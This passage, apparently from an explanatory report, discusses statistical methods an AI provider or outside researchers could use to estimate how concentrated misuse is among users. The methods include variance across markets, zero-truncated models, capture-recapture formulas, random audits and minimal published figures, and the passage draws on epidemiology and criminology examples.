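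Anthropic's child safety figures also omit the number of accounts involved. The company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 concerned files that matched known abuse material. For the previous six months, it published the number of pieces of content, 5,005, instead of the number of reports, so the two figures can't be compared to measure growth.

OpenAI may file several reports about one user, so the number of users reported could be far smaller than the number of reports. Even if OpenAI published the number of users, readers could calculate only the average number of reports per user, not how unevenly the reports were spread among them.

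## Which data would answer the question

A provider can link misuse events to accounts, merge accounts that seem to belong to one actor, and calculate the share of events caused by the most active tenth of actors. It doesn't need to infer that share from growth in reports. Regulators and outside researchers often see only totals, so they would benefit most from a method that uses totals.

In Europe, some researchers may soon get more than totals. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, after it passed 45 million average monthly users in the EU (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine,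 2026). But the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unclear how far the rules cover conversations that don't search the web. Researchers without approval can get only publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

### Totals from many small groups

The best method based on totals would compare many small markets over the same month, instead of measuring growth from day to day. For each market, the provider would publish the number of active users, N, and the number of misuse events. Only events flagged by one unchanged scanner would count. If a flag led staff to search the account's history and find 50 more events, those 50 would not count, which avoids the problem of batch reporting. The provider would also have to leave flagged accounts open until the end of the month, because closing each account at its first flag would limit it to one event and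 make misuse look evenly spread.

Suppose that users' monthly rates of misuse have mean m and variance s², including the many users whose rate is zero. If users act independently, the variance between markets of the same size is

Var(events per user) = τ² + (m + s²)/N

where τ² is the variance in average misuse between markets. The formula resembles the one Pozderac and Skinner derived for counties with different average growth, but N is now the number of active users instead of past cases. New misuse therefore doesn't have to come from earlier misuse.

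Plotting the variance against 1/N gives a straight line. Its slope is m + s², which combines luck with differences between people, and its intercept at 1/N = 0 is τ². The analyst can calculate m from the overall average and subtract it from the slope to get s².

The table applies this to the two populations from the earlier example about market differences. In both, 1 percent of users misuse the model, twice a month on average. In the equal population, these users all misuse it at the same rate, while in the unequal one, a tenth of them cause 78 percent of the misuse. Average misuse varies between markets by 50 percent, which was enough to make the simple variance-to-mean ratio unusable.

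| Active users per market | Variance if misusers are equal (millionths) | Variance if misusers are unequal (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 219 | 624 |
| 5,000 | 112 | 152 |
| 50,000 | 101 | 105 |

The largest markets look almost the same in both populations because nearly all of their variance comes from differences between places, but they still show how large τ² is. The rise from the largest markets to the smallest gives a slope of 0.06 for the equal population and 0.26 for the unequal one.

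Events missed at random bias k in the county data, but they would not bias it here, because the provider knows N and doesn't have to estimate it from the events.

When the same patients are admitted to hospital repeatedly, admission counts vary more between districts. *The Multiple Admission Factor (MAF) in Small Area Variation*, by Cain and Diehr, uses data from Washington State to calculate the factor by which repeat admissions increase this variance. The factor was close to 1 for many types of admission but above 2 for some, where ignoring it would make a standard test statistic more than twice as large as it should be. Cain and Diehr could correct comparisons between districts because they knew how often patients returned. An outsider studying misuse would have to work in the other direction and estimate how often the same people return from the variation between places.

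### What the slope would leave open

The slope doesn't show how many people misuse the model. Across all users, k is 0.01 for the equal population and 0.0017 for the unequal one. Both values are small because 99 percent of users never misuse the model. To find the concentration among misusers, an outsider would also need to know that they make up 1 percent of users. In the unequal population, k among misusers is then 0.2, while in the equal one the 1 percent figure accounts for all the variation. Even then, the top-10-percent share depends on the assumed distribution, as it did for COVID-19.

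People who act together would also steepen the slope, and one actor with accounts in many markets would flatten it. Small markets may differ more than large ones, perhaps because a single news story or online forum reaches most of their users. Differences between markets would then shrink as N grows, and the analyst would mistake some of those differences for differences between people.

A provider could remove differences between places by assigning users to groups at random and publishing a total for each group. The groups would differ only in which users they contained, so τ² would be zero. The provider would have to put all accounts it had linked to one actor in the same group, or the busiest actors would be split across groups. Group totals reveal little about any one user, so a provider might publish them even if it refused to release account records.

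### How precise the estimate would be

A variance estimated from R groups has a typical relative error of about √(2/(R − 1)), if the group totals follow a bell curve. This standard formula gives 20 percent for 50 groups and 2.6 percent for 3,000.

The slope is less precise because it depends on the difference between two variances. With 50 markets of 500 users and 50 of 50,000, the slope for the equal population would typically be off by about 40 percent, which is still accurate enough to tell 0.06 from 0.26.

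When a few people cause most events, a few groups have extremely high totals and the error grows. The formula becomes

relative error ≈ √(2/(R − 1) + κ/R)

where κ, the excess kurtosis, measures how much more often extreme values occur than under a bell curve. For a county with one COVID-19 case, Pozderac and Skinner's estimates and their gamma distribution imply a κ of about 64. Their minimum of 250 counties would then give an error of 52 percent at that count, instead of the 9 percent expected under a bell curve. Even 3,000 counties would give 15 percent instead of 2.6.

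The method is therefore least precise when misuse is most concentrated. Larger groups have smaller κ, but differences between places affect them more. Random groups avoid this trade-off. With 1,000 random groups of 500 users, the error for the unequal population would be about 7 percent.

### How many accounts have one event, two events and so on

If a provider published the number of distinct accounts as well as the number of events, outsiders could calculate the average number of events per account. A histogram showing how many accounts had one event, how many had two, and so on would be much more informative, because anyone could use it to calculate what share of detected events came from the tenth of accounts with the most events.

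Like other abuse records, the histogram would leave out people with no detected events. A zero-truncated model corrects for this by using the probability of each count among people who have at least one event:

P(n, given at least one) = P(n)/(1 − P(0))

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Inferencing superspreading potential using zero-truncated negative binomial model*, tested this on simulated outbreaks after deleting 40 to 80 percent of the people who infected nobody. The truncated model gave less biased estimates than the ordinary one. It also gave the lower k of 0.37 mentioned earlier for the Chinese records. In Hong Kong, where the records included 46 cases with no known link to others, the change was smaller, from 0.42 to 0.32. When the team removed those 46 cases, the ordinary model's estimate rose to 0.55.

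The correction would be unreliable for the Grok users described earlier, because too many of them had exactly one case for any negative binomial distribution to fit. *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture–recapture data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models this surplus of ones, called one-inflation, by assuming that some individuals appear exactly once and the rest follow an ordinary distribution. It also provides a test for whether the surplus exists. But the surplus could come from curious people who tried something once or from persistent people whose accounts the provider closed.

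Sample size matters too. In Lloyd-Smith's simulations, estimates of k from complete records of only 10 or 30 people tended to be too high, and the bias shrank as the sample grew towards 300.

### Estimating how many misusers nobody has caught

Criminologists have used the number of people caught once, twice or more to estimate how many were never caught. If offenders in some group each have a 25 percent chance of being caught at least once, each one the police catch represents three they don't.

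van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003) applied this idea in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*. In five Dutch police regions, police caught 2,561 people with illegal firearms once in 1998 and 1999, 72 people twice and five people three times. If everyone had the same chance of being caught, there would have been about 44,000 offenders in total. Allowing the chance to vary with age, sex, region and criminal record raised the estimate to about 63,000, with a 95 percent range of 44,000 to 81,000. Police had caught only about 4 percent of them.

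A simpler formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses only f₁, the number of people caught once, and f₂, the number caught twice. If everyone is caught at the same average rate λ, the numbers caught zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number never caught is therefore f₁²/(2f₂). If rates differ, the true number is at least this large, so adding the n people who were caught gives a lower bound:

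total ≥ n + f₁²/(2f₂)

*A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2009) illustrates this with 3,346 methamphetamine users who had contact with treatment services in Bangkok. Of these, 3,114 had one contact and 163 had two. Chao's formula gives a total of about 33,000 users, while a model that assumes everyone has the same contact rate gives only 15,000.

Suppose a scanner on an AI model flags 300 accounts once in a month, 60 twice and 20 three or more times. Assume that each account belongs to one person, that the scanner flags events independently, and that being flagged doesn't change what anyone does. Then at least 300²/(2 × 60) = 750 misusers went unflagged, and the total is at least 380 + 750 = 1,130. If all misusers were flagged at the same rate, only about nine accounts would have three or more flags. Because 20 do, the rates probably differ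 and the true total is probably higher than 1,130.

The total number of misusers also affects the top-10-percent share. Suppose the 20 busiest accounts have 100 of the 520 flagged events. The busiest tenth of the 380 flagged accounts (38 accounts) then have 26 percent of the events, while the busiest tenth of all 1,130 misusers (113 people) have 49 percent. However, chance alone would give the top tenth of all misusers about 42 percent, because most of them have no flagged events.

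The assumption that being flagged changes nothing would often be false. OpenAI immediately bans accounts in which it finds child sexual abuse material, so it is unlikely to catch the same account twice. If the provider in the example had closed a random half of the accounts at their first flag, it would have seen about 340 accounts once, 30 twice and 10 three or more times. The formula would then give a total of at least 2,300, about twice the original estimate, although the number of misusers had not changed. If the provider had closed every account at its first flag, f₂ would be zero and the formula would give no answer. People who return under new accounts also inflate the estimate, because one person caught twice looks like two people caught once.

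van der Heijden and colleagues discuss this problem for offenders who go to prison or become more careful after an arrest. They also found duplicate entries for the same arrest in the police files, which would have made the estimate too low if they had remained. And the method can't count people whom the police could never catch, such as someone who keeps a gun buried at home. A provider likewise couldn't estimate misuse in a language that its scanner doesn't recognise at all.

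### Checking conversations at random

In a random audit, reviewers read randomly chosen conversations and record which ones involve misuse and which actors they belong to. The audit therefore doesn't depend on what users report or what a scanner recognises. Reviewers can estimate the total amount of misuse from the share of these conversations that involve it, and its concentration from how often two of the misuse conversations belong to the same actor.

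If actors have x₁, x₂ and so on misuse conversations, and T in total, the chance that two randomly chosen ones belong to the same actor is

sum of x(x − 1) over all actors / [T(T − 1)]

With 1,000 misusers and 2,000 misuse conversations, this chance is about 0.1 percent for the equal population above and 0.6 percent for the unequal one. A sample of 100 misuse conversations contains 4,950 pairs, so reviewers would expect about five matching pairs in the equal population and 30 in the unequal one.

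Dutch roadside checks are a comparable way of finding offenders. Van der Heijden and colleagues say that police found most of the drunk drivers they caught by stopping and checking every passing driver, so few arrests depended on whom the police already suspected. In 2000, police in the five regions caught 9,419 of an estimated total of at least 114,000 drunk drivers. The chance of being caught at least once was about 11 percent in the Rotterdam region and 6 percent in two others. Even when police check everyone who passes, a drunk driver's chance of being caught depends on how many checks there are and how often that person drives drunk.

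The main difficulty for an AI provider is the number of conversations reviewers would have to read. If one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse, finding 100 examples would mean reading about 100,000 conversations. Reading so many private conversations would also intrude on people who had done nothing wrong.

The provider could reduce the work by reviewing, say, one in ten conversations that a scanner had flagged and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each misuse conversation would then count as ten if it had been flagged and as 10,000 if it hadn't, so a single unflagged example could change the estimate greatly from one audit to the next. Reviewers would also miss misuse that looks innocent in any single conversation, such as malware that someone builds in parts across several accounts.

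### Removing the busiest accounts as a test

If the provider removes the busiest accounts, misuse should fall by the share those accounts cause. Similarly, Pozderac and Skinner's result implies that isolating the most infectious tenth of cases would prevent 81 percent of new infections. They could not test this because county totals don't identify individuals.

A provider could make a similar prediction and test it, as long as it allowed for luck in last month's counts. If misusers' rates follow a gamma distribution with mean m and dispersion parameter k, someone who committed x events last month can be expected to commit

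m(k + x)/(k + m)

events next month. Suppose the average is two events and an account had ten. If k is 0.1, the expected number for next month is 9.6. If k is 1, it is 7.3, and if everyone has the same rate, it is only two. Adding up these numbers for the busiest tenth of accounts gives the predicted fall from closing them.

To test the prediction, the provider could close the busiest tenth of accounts in a randomly chosen half of its markets, then do the same in the other half a month later. Suppose those accounts commit 60 percent of that month's misuse in the markets where they are still open. If misuse is only 35 percent lower in the markets where they were closed, people have probably returned under new accounts or others have taken their place. If it is more than 60 percent lower, some of the remaining misusers may have been copying the people removed, or the closures may have deterred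 them. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's study of Reddit made a similar comparison.

The test would measure what enforcement achieves, which no histogram can show. But misusers who moved to another company's model would look as if they had stopped. The provider would also have to leave known misusers active for a month, which would be hard to defend if the misuse were seriously harmful. It could limit the test to milder misuse, but heavy misusers in that group might react differently from people committing fraud or developing malware.

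### The least a provider would need to publish

To put limits on the top-10-percent share of detected misuse, an outsider needs at least the number of events, T, and the number of distinct actors behind them, D. Both must come from the same scanner and the same period. Every actor in the count has at least one event, so the least active 90 percent have at least 0.9D events between them, and the busiest tenth can have no more than

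1 − 0.9D/T

of the total. They must have at least a tenth. These limits are narrow only when the average is low. At 20 events per actor, they allow anything from 10 to 95.5 percent.

The Grok study by Fontana and colleagues found 1,526 cases from 839 users. The table shows how the possible range for the busiest 84 users' share of those cases narrows as an outsider learns a few more numbers.

| Published figures | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
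|---|---|---|
| 1,526 cases and 839 users | 11% | 51% |
| Also, 669 users had exactly one case | 28% | 45% |
| Also, the nine most active users had 309 cases | 39% | 45% |

Four numbers that identify no one are enough to narrow the range to six percentage points, with no assumption about the distribution. If the provider published the number of events from the busiest tenth of actors, outsiders could calculate their exact share of detected misuse. The number of actors with exactly two events would also let outsiders apply Chao's formula, if the provider explained when it closes accounts.

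The provider would need to say how it linked accounts to actors, because counting one actor's 20 accounts as 20 people could make the limits wrong. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI now publish are not enough to calculate even the widest of these ranges.
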